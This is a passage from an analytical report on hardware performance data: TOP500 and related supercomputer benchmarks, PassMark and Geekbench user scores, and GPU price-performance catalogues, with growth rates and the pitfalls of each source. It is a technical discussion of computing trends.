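Most of the difference comes from how the two programs use memory. Linpack can split its table of coefficients into blocks, load a block into the processor's cache and use each number many times before fetching the next block. HPCG imitates a physical simulation on a three-dimensional grid. Each point interacts only with itself and its 26 nearest neighbours, so each equation has at most 27 non-zero coefficients, even if there are billions of equations. For each coefficient, the program typically reads 12 bytes (8 for the value and 4 for its position) and does one multiplication and one addition, which is a sixth of an operation per byte.

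At about 6 bytes per floating-point operation, running HPCG at 22 petaflop/s requires about 132 petabytes a second from memory, or 2.9 terabytes a second for each processor. In some steps of HPCG, calculating a point also requires values just calculated for its neighbours, and in others every processor must wait for a sum over the whole machine.

Most real programs do more arithmetic per byte than HPCG and less than Linpack, so the two results are better read as a range for the performance a machine is likely to reach. LineShine's Linpack result is 100 times its HPCG result, and Fugaku's is 28 times. Someone running a simulation that moves a lot of data through memory might reasonably prefer a machine that ranks lower on the TOP500.

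### Mixed precision and energy

TOP500 publishes two more rankings that use the same type of problem. HPL-MxP lets the machine first solve the equations in low precision, a shortcut that Linpack forbids. The machine then calculates in FP64 how far the answer is from satisfying the equations, solves for a correction, and repeats until the result is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The score is still based on ⅔n³ operations, so it shows how much faster the machine gets to the same answer. The test uses equations chosen so that this method works well, which it would not do for every real problem.

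Green500 ranks machines by Linpack speed divided by electrical power. The table compares the test results for six machines from June 2026, with HPCG and HPL-MxP scores shown relative to Linpack.

| Machine | Linpack, petaflop/s | HPCG ÷ Linpack | HPL-MxP ÷ Linpack | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 1.0% | 9.2 | 60.9 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 1.0% | 8.4 | 55.0 |
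| Aurora | 1,012 | 0.6% | 11.5 | 26.2 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 3.6% | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 2.8% | 24.4 | – |

LineShine falls to fourth place on HPL-MxP because it has no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, uses Nvidia B200 chips designed for AI. It ranks 21st on Linpack but seventh on HPL-MxP and eighth on HPCG. It does better on HPCG than on Linpack because its chips have fast memory and relatively little FP64 arithmetic, so memory speed limits them less.

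KAIROS, a small machine in Toulouse that ranked 445th on the main list in June, leads the Green500 with 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt. The next two machines have the same design but are larger, and TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly with size. Dividing KAIROS's listed performance of 3.046 petaflop/s by its listed power of 46 kilowatts gives only 66 gigaflop/s per watt, probably because sites can submit a separate run tuned to save power, while the power column describes the ordinary run. A study of energy efficiency should consistently use either the published ratio or the one calculated from the two columns.

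### Does emulated FP64 count?

Nvidia's emulated FP64 is hard to place in this scheme. It uses low-precision circuits, as HPL-MxP does, but each matrix multiplication is about as accurate as a 64-bit one, so the solution needs no refinement.

The best-known emulation method is the Ozaki scheme, named after Katsuhisa Ozaki. It cuts each number into short slices, multiplies the slices exactly and adds up the products. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, which fit into eight slices of 7 bits. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of another takes 64 small multiplications, but 28 of the products are too small to matter, which leaves 36. Emulation with eight slices is therefore faster only if the chip does small multiplications more than 36 times as fast as FP64 ones. Rubin's 8-bit integer speed is only 7.6 times its FP64 speed, so emulation with 8-bit integers would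 be slower. Its 16-bit and FP8 tensor speeds are 121 and 530 times its FP64 speed, so emulation could still be faster with those formats even if they need more slices. Nvidia's figure of 200 TFLOP/s is six times the chip's native FP64 speed.

Such a gain could reorder the ranking. A hypothetical machine with 10,000 Rubin chips that reached 80% of its peak on Linpack would score 264 petaflop/s with native arithmetic, ranking 13th on the November list, and 1,600 petaflop/s with emulation, ranking third.

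The rule on shortcuts does not clearly cover emulation. It requires ⅔n³ operations in double precision (FP64) and excludes Strassen's method and low-precision solving with refinement, but emulation is neither of these. Supporters of counting emulated runs can argue that the answer passes the same accuracy check and that Linpack has never restricted how a chip's circuits compute a product. But the rule excludes refined answers from HPL-MxP even though they would pass the check too, which suggests that it is meant to reward 64-bit arithmetic and not just 64-bit answers. On that reading, emulated runs belong in a separate column.

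The other disagreement is about whether a good emulated Linpack score would be a useful guide to performance on scientific work. Researchers at AMD, which still builds strong native FP64 into chips like El Capitan's, have argued that emulation does well on benchmarks but has not yet been shown to work well in physical simulations. Linpack is an easy case because it fills its equations with random numbers of similar size. A simulation that combines very large and very small numbers needs more slices to cover the wider range, or it loses accuracy. Emulation also speeds up only matrix multiplication, so it would barely speed up HPCG.

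For now the issue doesn't affect the top ten machines, which all have measured speeds below their listed peaks. If a future entry exceeds its native FP64 peak, emulation will be the obvious explanation, and anyone fitting a trend should leave that entry out or treat it as the start of a new series.

### Growth since 1993

The fastest machine on the first list, in June 1993, ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s. By November 2006 the record was 280,600 gigaflop/s, and by November 2026 it was 2.198 exaflop/s. Growth per year is the ratio of two speeds raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus 1:

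- 1993 to 2006: (280,600 ÷ 59.7)^(1/13.42) − 1 = 88%
- 2006 to 2026: (2,198,400,000 ÷ 280,600)^(1/20) − 1 = 57%

The doubling time rose from 13 months to nearly 19. But 2006 is a poor place to divide the record, because growth was fastest just after that year. The next table adds the June 2013 list, in which China's Tianhe-2 took first place. Speeds are in teraflop/s, and the brackets give yearly growth since the row above.

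| List | Fastest machine | All 500 together | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0597 | 1.17 | 0.00042 |
| November 2006 | 280.6 (88%) | 3,530 (82%) | 2.74 (92%) |
| June 2013 | 33,860 (107%) | 223,000 (88%) | 96.6 (72%) |
| November 2026 | 2,198,400 (36%) | 19,570,000 (40%) | 2,857 (29%) |

The 57% figure is an average of 107% and 36%, so it doesn't describe growth in either period. Tianhe-2 was unusually large for its time, which makes later growth look slower, but growth measured from the previous record holder, Titan in November 2012, is still only 41% a year. Frontier became the first listed exascale machine in June 2022, at 1.102 exaflop/s. The record has only doubled since then, growing 19% a year up to LineShine's debut.

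The slowdown appeared first at the bottom of the list. In 2014 the editors reported that the speed of the 500th machine had grown by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that. Very large new machines at the top kept the slowdown from showing in the combined total until about 2013.

The total also grows unevenly. It rose by 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine alone accounted for 59% of the increase. The ten fastest machines now provide half of the total. The performance of the 500th machine depends much less on single projects, so it is the best of the three series for tracking ordinary supercomputers, as long as the list's coverage stays the same.

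Morgan observes that supercomputing has fallen behind a doubling every two years, and blames budgets much more than technology. The table fits the observation, since growth of 36% a year is a doubling every 2.2 years. The explanation is difficult to check because TOP500 doesn't record prices, but its power figures help. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts and LineShine draws 42.2. LineShine is 65 times as fast because it is 27 times as efficient (a gain of 28% a year) and draws 2.4 times as much power (a rise of 7% a year).

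If speed had kept growing at 88% a year and efficiency had improved only as much as it did, the top machine would now need about 3 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. No science ministry has paid for a machine that needs so much power. In that sense Morgan is right that money is the limit. But faster gains in efficiency would have made money less of a limit, so technology is also partly responsible for the slowdown.

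### Which machines are missing

China had 226 machines on the list in June 2020, more than any other country. In November 2026 it had 18, which put it seventh, while the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China kept building supercomputers, but Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU only supercomputer* reports that it stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the US put export restrictions on several Chinese supercomputing organisations. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit.

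Outsiders learned of two of these machines from papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. Morgan puts OceanLight's theoretical peak at about 1.5 exaflop/s and Tianhe-3A's at 2.05 exaflop/s, almost the same as Frontier's. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) described China as no longer taking part. LineShine appeared in June 2026, but TOP500 says that no other big Chinese system followed it that November.

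The gap matters more for dates and national comparisons than for the long-run growth of the record. If the list had included OceanLight, its first exascale machine could have been in China and appeared before 2022. Without LineShine, El Capitan would still be first, and growth since 2013 would be 34% a year instead of 36%.

The list also includes machines that some people think should not be there. Morgan ignores a large group of machines at cloud and telecoms companies, mainly in China, because the machines do no real scientific computing and "everyone knows it". Their owners ran Linpack once and then put the hardware to commercial use. One newcomer in November 2026 is broadly of this type. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes it as a China Telecom cloud platform with Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators.

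Most AI clusters are absent from the list, although many would qualify easily. Samsung's SSC-24 Energy Module ranked 363rd in June with 3.82 petaflop/s, and its core count matches that of ten servers with eight H100 chips each. At that rate, about 410,000 H100s would equal the Linpack total of the whole list, while Epoch AI estimates the world's AI capacity at over 15 million H100-equivalents. The comparison is rough, because H100-equivalents measure AI performance and some accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, have no FP64 circuits. Still, it shows that the list now covers little of the world's new hardware. An AI company gains little from a Linpack score, and a full run takes an expensive cluster out of service for hours.

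Missing machines can also distort the growth rate. Suppose TOP500 was complete in June 2013 but included only half of the eligible machines at every speed by June 2026. The true 500th machine in 2026 would then be the one listed as 250th, which ran at 6.75 petaflop/s, compared with 2.66 for the one listed as 500th. The 500th machine's speed would have grown by 39% a year over that period instead of 29%. That would still be a clear slowdown from the earlier 72% a year, but considerably milder than the one in the published lists. The share of missing machines may well be larger than half.

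### The record low of November 2026

The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, which TOP500 called the fewest ever "by a wide margin". The list a year earlier had about 45, an estimate based on The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, which counts 11 new machines without accelerators, or 24.4% of all the new machines. At 27 replacements every six months, renewing the whole list would take over nine years.

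The list's total performance rose 4.4% in half a year. About two fifths of that rise came from the largest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, which entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s. The speed needed for 500th place rose by 7.3%, and the speed needed for 50th place rose by 12%.

The organisers pointed to a shift towards AI "factories" and from record-breaking machines to ones that serve many tasks and users, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). *Оновлення рейтингу TOP500 зафіксувало незмінну першу десятку суперкомп'ютерів* (2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, says more directly that hardware is flowing into commercial AI data centres. Shilov (2026) gives the same reason in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. ServerNews instead describes a mature market in which the leaders keep their places.

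The AI explanation is more convincing, since total demand for accelerators is growing very quickly. But it combines two effects that the list can't separate. Scientific computing may really be slowing down, with laboratories buying fewer machines because AI companies have taken the chips or driven up their price. Or the list may just be missing new machines that belong to companies that don't submit them. Counting public laboratories' orders and retirements, which TOP500 doesn't record, would help to tell the two apart.

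## PassMark, Geekbench and other scores uploaded by users

SPEC and TOP500 hold few results from the computers most people own. PassMark and Geekbench cover those machines by collecting scores from users. Anyone can run the test program, which times a set of tasks for a few minutes and uploads the score and the processor's model name to a public website. PassMark averages the uploads for each model. Geekbench's results website, the Geekbench Browser, publishes charts by model and also shows the individual uploads.

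PassMark's *Multithreaded CPU Desktop Benchmarks* (2026) ranks 801 desktop processors. PassMark advertises over a million benchmarked CPUs, as it did in December 2020. It collected about 287,000 desktop and laptop results in 2024 alone, so the real total must be well above a million. Geekbench numbers its results, and the numbers for version 6 have passed 15 million.

New chips appear in PassMark's data quickly because PassMark needs only two uploads to list a model and sometimes accepts one. It also covers ordinary PCs far better than SPEC, where nearly all recent results are for server chips.

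### What the programs test

PassMark's *CPU Test Information* describes the nine CPU tests in the company's PerformanceTest program. Eight of them run a copy on every core at the same time, so they measure throughput. These tests cover arithmetic on whole numbers, arithmetic on fractional numbers, compression, encryption, a search for prime numbers, sorting, a physics simulation, and instructions that handle several numbers at once. The ninth test uses only one core.

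Nobody outside the company can inspect the program's source code, but its staff have published the scoring formula in a forum thread, PassMark's *Formula CPU mark, memory mark and disk mark*:

CPU Mark = 1.65 × 9 ÷ (1/(w₁x₁) + 1/(w₂x₂) + … + 1/(w₉x₉))

Each x is the result of one test, and each w is a fixed weight that puts the tests on similar scales. A user who applied the formula to a Chromebook's results got 14.7, although the program had displayed 2,149, because the mobile version shows compression in megabytes a second and the formula uses kilobytes a second. With the units converted, the formula gives 2,148.

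The CPU Mark formula is a harmonic mean, so the weakest results affect the score most. Doubling the Chromebook's weakest result, for the instructions that handle several numbers at once, would raise its CPU Mark by 15%, while doubling its single-core result would raise it by 1%.

On very large chips, the single-core result limits the CPU Mark. If a hypothetical processor had a CPU Mark of 150,000 and a single-core result of 4,000, doubling its eight other results, as twice as many cores might do, would raise the mark by only 32%. The mark could not exceed about 292,000 however many cores were added. The trend in the top CPU Marks therefore understates growth in throughput.

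Geekbench gives separate single-core and multi-core scores. Its tasks are closer to everyday use, according to the version 7 documentation quoted in IT之家's *Geekbench 7 CPU跑分工具现身，首批成绩出炉* (2026). They include compressing files in three formats, planning 24 routes on maps of Waterloo and Toronto, displaying web pages and PDFs, and compiling a program. MacRumors' *Geekbench 7 Launches With Redesigned Multi-Core and GPU Benchmarks* (2026) also lists speech recognition with Whisper, which SPEC rejected for its own suite, and a physics engine used in popular video games.

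Volunteer-computing projects collect benchmark scores as a by-product. Asteroids@home uses BOINC, a program that uses home computers' spare time for research. BOINC runs the Whetstone test, a small floating-point program from the 1970s, before it assigns work. A user on Computer Hope describes the resulting list, which gives average GFLOP/s per core and per computer for each CPU model.

A similar table from another project, GAVIP-GC's *CPU performance* (2026), shows how such a list can mislead. It gives the 16-core AMD Ryzen 9 7950X an average of 49.86 cores per computer at 5.84 GFLOP/s each, or 291 GFLOP/s. Each core can run two threads, but even counting threads as cores would give only 32. Some volunteers may have set BOINC to act as if their computers had more cores. The per-core figure is safer to use, but it covers only simple arithmetic. An Intel Xeon in the same table does 4.94 GFLOP/s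 per core at a listed 2.4 gigahertz, or about two operations per cycle, whereas the server cores in the earlier peak calculations could do 32 per cycle.

### Who uploads, and in what condition

According to PassMark's *Notes on the Graphs*, people who like to test their computers often like to overclock them too, which means running a chip faster than its maker intended. PassMark moves a result to a separate chart if the measured clock speed is more than 90 megahertz above the factory limit. On that chart, Intel's Core i5-2500K scored 27% higher than on the main one. But modern chips raise their own clock speeds when they can, which makes overclocking harder to detect, so some overclocked results probably remain in the main averages.

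Other machines run below their normal speed, as a laptop may on battery power or when it gets hot. Since version 11, PerformanceTest has warned laptop users about power-saving settings and recorded the setting with the result. Geekbench also receives scores from rented virtual machines that use only part of a server. In October 2025, it listed a multi-core score of 858 for a virtual machine with two cores of an Intel Xeon Gold 6122, less than a third of the score of a four-core Surface laptop on the same page. Anyone who averages scores by model name has to remove such entries first.

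A chip's early average score can also change. AMD's Threadripper PRO 3995WX led PassMark's *List of Benchmarked CPUs* (2020) in December 2020 with 88,731. Eighteen months later, PassMark's *List of Benchmarked CPUs* (2022) listed it at 83,116, 6% lower. Perhaps the first buyers had better cooling or took more care with their settings. A researcher who records every chip's score in its first few weeks might overestimate the performance of new chips.

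Some scores are wrong. Geekbench's list of the highest single-core results for version 6 includes an Android device at 15,358 and a Core i7-12700 at 6,705. The scale is calibrated so that an i7-12700 scores 2,500, so the second result is 2.7 times what it should be. Its multi-core score is also exactly 6,705, which is implausible for a 12-core chip. Adding one such result to 20 correct ones would raise the average by 8% and leave the median unchanged, so medians are better for analysing individual uploads.

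### When the test changes

The two companies handle new versions differently. When PassMark changes its tests, it rescales the overall score, the CPU Mark, to keep it close to the old one. Version 10 replaced the compression test, changed the encryption methods and turned on compiler optimisations that version 9 had disabled. Individual test results rose a lot, but PassMark rescaled the CPU Mark to offset this. Its staff say the mark is roughly comparable across all versions, but advise comparing scores from the same version where possible.

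AI Impacts wondered whether the meaning of a Geekbench score might change even within one labelled version. PassMark's *PerformanceTest 11 Version History* shows that this can happen with PassMark scores. In January 2022, an update to the Android edition of version 10 made encryption much faster on ARM chips by using instructions the old code had ignored. In August 2024, PassMark fixed a fault in version 11 that had made one graphics result ten times too low.

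Version 12, in public testing since July 2026, will bring a larger break. In *PerformanceTest V12 Alpha Release*, Simon (PassMark) (2026) announces separate single-core and multi-core scores, new tests on matrices and two common data formats, and the removal of the extended-instructions test. In November the company replaced the core tests again and warned that results from the two sets can't be compared directly. Version 12 also keeps older sets of tests available for longer, so researchers may be able to run old and new tests on the same machine and work out a conversion, as they do for SPEC.

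Geekbench instead starts a new scale for a new version by assigning a round number to a reference computer. Within that version, a doubled score means doubled performance. A user on PassMark's forum cites an older baseline of 4,000 for the Core i7-6600U, a laptop chip, and doubts that it scores that high. Version 6 set 2,500 for the Core i7-12700, and version 7 sets 2,500 for a Lenovo computer with AMD's Ryzen 7 7700, so equal scores in the two versions don't mean equal performance.

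Converting a score between Geekbench versions requires the baselines and a machine with results on both versions. AI Impacts' factor of five between versions 3 and 4 came from memory, so it is a poor basis for conversion. Uploads for the Core i7-12700H give measured ratios between versions 3 and 6. The version 3 results are on Geekbench (2025), and the version 6 results are on a separate page.

| Core i7-12700H | Version 3 | Version 6 | Version 3 ÷ version 6 |
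|---|---|---|---|
| Single-core score | 6,908 | 2,581 | 2.7 |
| Multi-core score | 54,305 | 12,597 | 4.3 |
| Multi-core ÷ single-core | 7.9 | 4.9 | – |

An old single-core score of 3,000 therefore converts to 3,000 ÷ 2.68, or about 1,120. Using the same factor for the multi-core score would give this chip 20,300 on version 6, which is 61% too high. The multi-core factor of 4.3 works for this chip because it was calculated from this chip's scores, but it could be far off for a chip with 4 or 64 cores. Version 6 has the cores work together on one task, so adding cores raises the score less than it does when each core works on its own copy.

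Geekbench 7 changes the multi-core score again. Tasks that gain little from several cores, such as displaying a web page, now count only towards the single-core score (Bergmann 2026, *Kurz notiert*). IT之家 reports an early comparison in which Apple's M5 MacBook Pro had a higher multi-core score and a lower single-core score than on version 6. Converting between versions therefore requires a separate factor for each score, even for the same computer. A researcher can still convert single-core scores using the median ratio between versions across many machines, but should check whether the ratio differs between Apple, Intel and AMD chips. For multi-core scores, starting a new series is safer.

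### New chips and the machines people test

A chart of PassMark scores over time may plot each processor's score against its release date, which shows what manufacturers offer. It may instead average the scores of all the machines tested in each year. A ten-year-old PC tested in 2025 then counts towards 2025, so the average depends on what people own and who chooses to run the test.

PassMark uses scores uploaded by users to chart the average CPU performance of Windows PCs, with data since 2004. In early 2025 the chart showed its first yearly drop (Tom's Hardware, *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance*, 2025).

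| Average CPU Mark | 2024 | Early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 26,436 (186,053 results) | 26,311 (47,810 results) | −0.5% |
| Laptops | 14,632 (101,316 results) | 14,130 (25,541 results) | −3.4% |

The average laptop score fell even though new chips had not become slower. A new Intel chip raised the best laptop score by 6.8%. The reverse had happened with desktops in 2024, when the average rose by 9.5% although no new chip beat the 2023 record holder. The highest CPU Mark rose from 88,731 in December 2020 to 175,727 in August 2025, or 16% a year.

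PassMark suggested that average CPU performance might have fallen because people were buying cheaper machines, or because Windows 11 or unwanted preinstalled software was slowing machines down. Tom's Hardware noted that the year had barely begun. Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* gives the period as 41 days and adds that the chart mixes results from versions 5 to 11 of the benchmark program.

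Another possible explanation is that the mix of users had changed by those 41 days, when PassMark was receiving about 1,170 desktop results a day, compared with 510 in 2024. Laptop results had also more than doubled. On 11 December 2024, PassMark had made all the standard tests free and started uploading results automatically, and only paying users could opt out. Until then, the sample had probably leaned towards enthusiasts and professionals.

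A modest difference between old and new users would be enough to produce the reported fall. Suppose the laptops of the earlier kind of user had improved by 5%, to 15,364, and these users kept uploading at the same rate. Newcomers would then make up 56% of results, and the overall average would fall as reported if theirs were 13,140, or 14% below that of the earlier kind of user. Comparing scores for the same chips before and after December 2024 would test this explanation. If those scores stayed the same, the mix of machines changed. If they fell, Windows or the test itself is a more likely cause.

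The first kind of chart is the right one for measuring progress in hardware. PassMark's new-chip charts help date processors, because its *Laptop & Portable CPU Performance* (2026) includes only models whose first result was uploaded in the previous 24 months. That first upload roughly indicates when a model was released. Users classify their own machines as laptops, however, and sometimes get it wrong.

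### Prices and the AI Impacts estimate

PassMark also divides each chip's score by its price, using the lowest current price from the retailers it has agreements with (*Top 150 Available Price Performance CPUs*, 2025). Old copies of the site in the Internet Archive therefore preserve past prices as well as scores.

AI Impacts looked at these copies in 2017. It estimated, from data covering about 2011 to 2017, that performance per dollar took 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold, whether measured by PassMark scores or theoretical peak FP32 performance. This is equivalent to 15% to 26% a year, compared with 78% at the earlier rate of tenfold every four years. AI Impacts saw no particular sign of further slowing within the period.

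AI Impacts also found signs in the archive that PassMark had changed its tests from time to time, which makes the PassMark half of the estimate less certain but doesn't affect the FP32 half. Coyle and Hampton's average for CPUs in 2005–15 also falls within the range, since a 19% yearly fall in cost is equivalent to 23% yearly growth in performance per dollar. Their performance data came from SPEC, but some of their prices came from the same archived PassMark pages, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

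The listed price of a chip can change sharply within weeks. On 27 August 2025, PassMark's *Intel vs AMD CPU Benchmarks* (2025) listed AMD's Threadripper PO 9975WX at $4,099. Thirteen days later, PassMark listed it at $6,377, with nearly the same score of about 110,000. Its performance per dollar fell from 26.9 points to 17.3. An older chip in the same line, the 5975WX, also scored 17.3 points per dollar in June 2022. Before inflation, performance per dollar in this product line therefore grew by 15% a year or not at all, depending on which copy of the page a researcher saved. Using the median of several months' prices for each chip would remove most of this noise.

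## Catalogues of GPU specifications and prices

Many public GPU datasets list each model's theoretical peak FLOP/s rather than test scores, along with its release date and often its launch price. Peak FLOP/s and launch price together give performance per dollar. The best-known result from these catalogues is a 2022 finding that FP32 performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years among GPUs released up to 2021. A 2020 analysis had estimated a doubling time of four to five years.

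### What the catalogues record

Wikipedia's list of Nvidia GPUs goes back to the company's first chips of 1995, and a second list covers AMD. AI Impacts thinks the FLOP/s figures in both are probably all theoretical peaks. For cards from before about 2006, the Nvidia list mostly gives drawing speeds in pixels per second and no FLOP/s. Price data is less complete. Nvidia sold some cards only to PC makers, so they never had a retail price, and the GeForce FX 5500 of 2004 is listed at three prices between $37 and $79.

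The hardware website TechPowerUp has a page for each GPU, including laptop, gaming, workstation and data centre models. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, used it to help list cards released up to 2025. They note that the site's performance figures mostly leave out tensor cores and so understate what recent chips can do on AI work.

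In 2018, the Median Group compiled data on 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) draws on TechPowerUp, the chip encyclopaedia WikiChip and makers' websites to cover 4,031 Intel, AMD and Nvidia products released since 2000, including 1,929 GPUs. The paper doesn't analyse prices, but later researchers took price-performance data on 413 GPUs from its dataset.

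Sun and colleagues found that GPU performance per watt doubled every three to four years. They also call rising clock rates the most important cause of faster GPUs, which is doubtful. Clock rates roughly tripled, from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. If the fastest GPUs doubled in speed every 2.7 years, as a later study found, they became about 22 times as fast in 12 years. Most of that increase must have come from adding arithmetic units.

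Catalogues can list different peak speeds for the same card because they use different clock rates. Nvidia's Quadro P2000, a workstation card from 2017, has 1,024 arithmetic units that each do two operations per cycle. Its peak is 2.20 TFLOP/s at the base clock of 1,076 megahertz and 38% higher, 3.03 TFLOP/s, at the boost clock of 1,480 megahertz. Nvidia's documents use boost clocks, but Sun and colleagues use base clocks because a chip can't run at its boost clock continuously. Older cards had no boost mode, so switching to boost clocks partway through a series makes progress look faster. A 38% jump spread over 15 years would add about two percentage points to yearly growth.

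For cards with two chips, such as Nvidia's Tesla K80, Sun and colleagues record the properties of only one chip. Dividing that chip's performance by the price of the whole card gives half the card's true performance per dollar.

### Karl Rupp's data and Intel's compliance figures

Karl Rupp's dataset covers general microprocessors and is much smaller. *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020) charts transistor counts, single-thread performance, clock rates, power and core counts from 1971 to 2019. The newest version, from 2022, runs to 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023). Geerolf's *Microprocessor Trend Data* counts 76 to 102 values for each quantity, or about two a year.

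Rupp started from data that Mark Horowitz, Francois Labonte and others had compiled, as Hatfield (2019) notes in *Supercomputer trend data*. Horowitz also co-authored CPU DB, so the two records probably overlap in their early years. Rupp measures single-thread performance with SPEC's integer scores, which compilers can distort. *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* attributes the recent gains in those scores mainly to compilers that vectorise and parallelise programs automatically.

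AI Impacts couldn't find Rupp's figures in Intel's export-compliance documents or in his other named source, a list of Intel's Xeon processors. It distrusted the export-compliance documents because of the repeated values, and also because their "FLOP" numbers didn't follow the trend it expected and were quite different from some other figures for the same processors. AI Impacts hadn't checked this thoroughly, and acknowledged that Rupp might have understood the documents better than it did.

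Repeated values need not be errors, since different chips can have the same peak. A four-core chip at 3 gigahertz that does 8 operations per core per cycle has a peak of 96 GFLOP/s, and so does a newer two-core chip that does 16 at the same clock rate. AI Impacts may have failed to find Rupp's figures because they belong to a separate dataset, as none of the five quantities in his trend data is FLOP/s. Until someone matches the figures chip by chip, calculating peaks from cores and clock rates is safer than copying either source.

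| Catalogue | Size | Prices | Newest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's Nvidia and AMD lists | most models | some launch prices | volunteers still update them |
| TechPowerUp | most models | many launch prices | 2025 or later |
| Median Group | 223 GPUs | yes | 2018 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,929 GPUs, 2,102 CPUs | for 413 GPUs | 2019 in the paper |
| Rupp | about 100 microprocessors | no | 2021 |
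| Intel's compliance documents | Intel processors | no | 2017 or later |

### Merging the sources into 470 GPUs

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the most thorough study of these price data in 2022. They combined the Median Group's 223 GPUs with the 413 from Sun and colleagues, then cut the total of 636 to 470:

- They removed models that appeared in both datasets.
- They merged versions of a product with essentially the same specifications, such as the Tesla K40c and K40d.
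- They dropped everything from before 2006. Of the 15 early GPUs they list, only the one in the Xbox 360 had a published FLOP/s figure, so they couldn't tell where the Median Group's numbers came from. Those chips also predate CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on GPUs.

They also deleted the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs, suspecting errors because the speeds were about 60 times lower than the same cards' FP32 speeds. The figures were probably right, since Nvidia's 2016 gaming cards ran FP16 at 1/64 of their FP32 speed. Omitting the figures is still sensible because nobody would buy such a card for FP16 work.

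Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance per dollar. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | GPUs | Doubling time, FLOP/s per dollar | Growth a year | Doubling time, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 33% | 2.31 years (2.14–2.51) |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 40% | 2.00 years (1.69–2.43) |
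| Best at each date, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 26% | 2.69 years (2.40–3.30) |
| All with FP16 data | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 35% | 2.91 years (1.94–5.83) |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu describe no adjustment for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 2% a year over the period, so in constant dollars the overall doubling time for performance per dollar would be about 2.3 years instead of 2.46. Across all 470 GPUs, performance grew by 0.300 a year in logarithmic terms and performance per dollar by 0.282, so the average card's price rose by 1.8% a year. After inflation, the price of a typical card hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement in performance per dollar came from faster chips.

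Only a quarter of the GPUs with known performance also had a known price. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore fitted the performance trend to all 1,848 GPUs with FLOP/s figures, and it matched the trend in their smaller sample almost exactly. This is good evidence that the smaller sample's performance trend is representative, but not that its prices are. The cards with known prices also tended to be faster than the rest.

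Hobbhahn and Besiroglu released their code but not the merged data, so outsiders can't check individual entries. They also don't explain how two datasets from 2018 and 2019 came to include cards from 2021. Presumably someone had updated one of them.

### Why the groups grew at different rates

The machine-learning group consists of GPUs that researchers used to train well-known AI models. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu went through 75 papers, found 42 GPU models and had data for 26 of them. The older ones offered average value for their time, and the newer ones were among the best. Part of the faster growth probably reflects laboratories choosing better cards. At these rates, the group gains 1.7-fold on the average GPU over ten years, which laboratories could achieve just by moving from average cards to good ones. The group's interval is also wide enough to contain the whole interval for all GPUs.

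The third group contains the GPU with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month. Its slower growth means typical cards were catching up with the best, whose lead roughly halved over 15 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu don't say why. Perhaps processors with built-in graphics replaced the worst-value cards, or perhaps the catalogues cover weak cards less well in later years.

They call the difference between this group and all GPUs statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap, and a rough test that treats the groups as separate samples puts the difference right at the usual 5% threshold. They judge that the true doubling time is about 2.5 years and that anything below 2 or above 3 is implausible. This seems fair for FP32 at catalogue prices, but the intervals don't allow for errors in those prices, and FP32 figures leave out the tensor cores that now do most AI arithmetic.

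### Why Bergal's estimate was slower

Asya Bergal had studied much the same question in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). For FP32, Bergal estimated a tenfold gain in 12.5 years at launch prices and in 17 years at the prices shops actually charged. These correspond to doubling times of 3.8 and 5.1 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give Bergal's result as a doubling time of 4.4 years, a figure that is not on Bergal's page but is close to the midpoint of the two.

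The gap between 2.46 and 5.1 years has several causes, and this table changes roughly one thing at a time.

| Estimate | Period | Price | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs | 2006–21 | catalogue | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, best GPUs | 2006–21 | catalogue | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Bergal, cheapest per FLOP/s | 2007–20 | launch | 3.8 years | 20% |
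| Bergal, cheapest per FLOP/s | 2011–19 | launch | 4.1 years | 19% |
| Bergal, cheapest per FLOP/s | 2011–20 | street | 5.1 years | 15% |

Differences in which hardware was selected account for the first seven percentage points. Bergal followed only the cheapest hardware at each date, so those results should be compared with the best GPUs rather than all 470.

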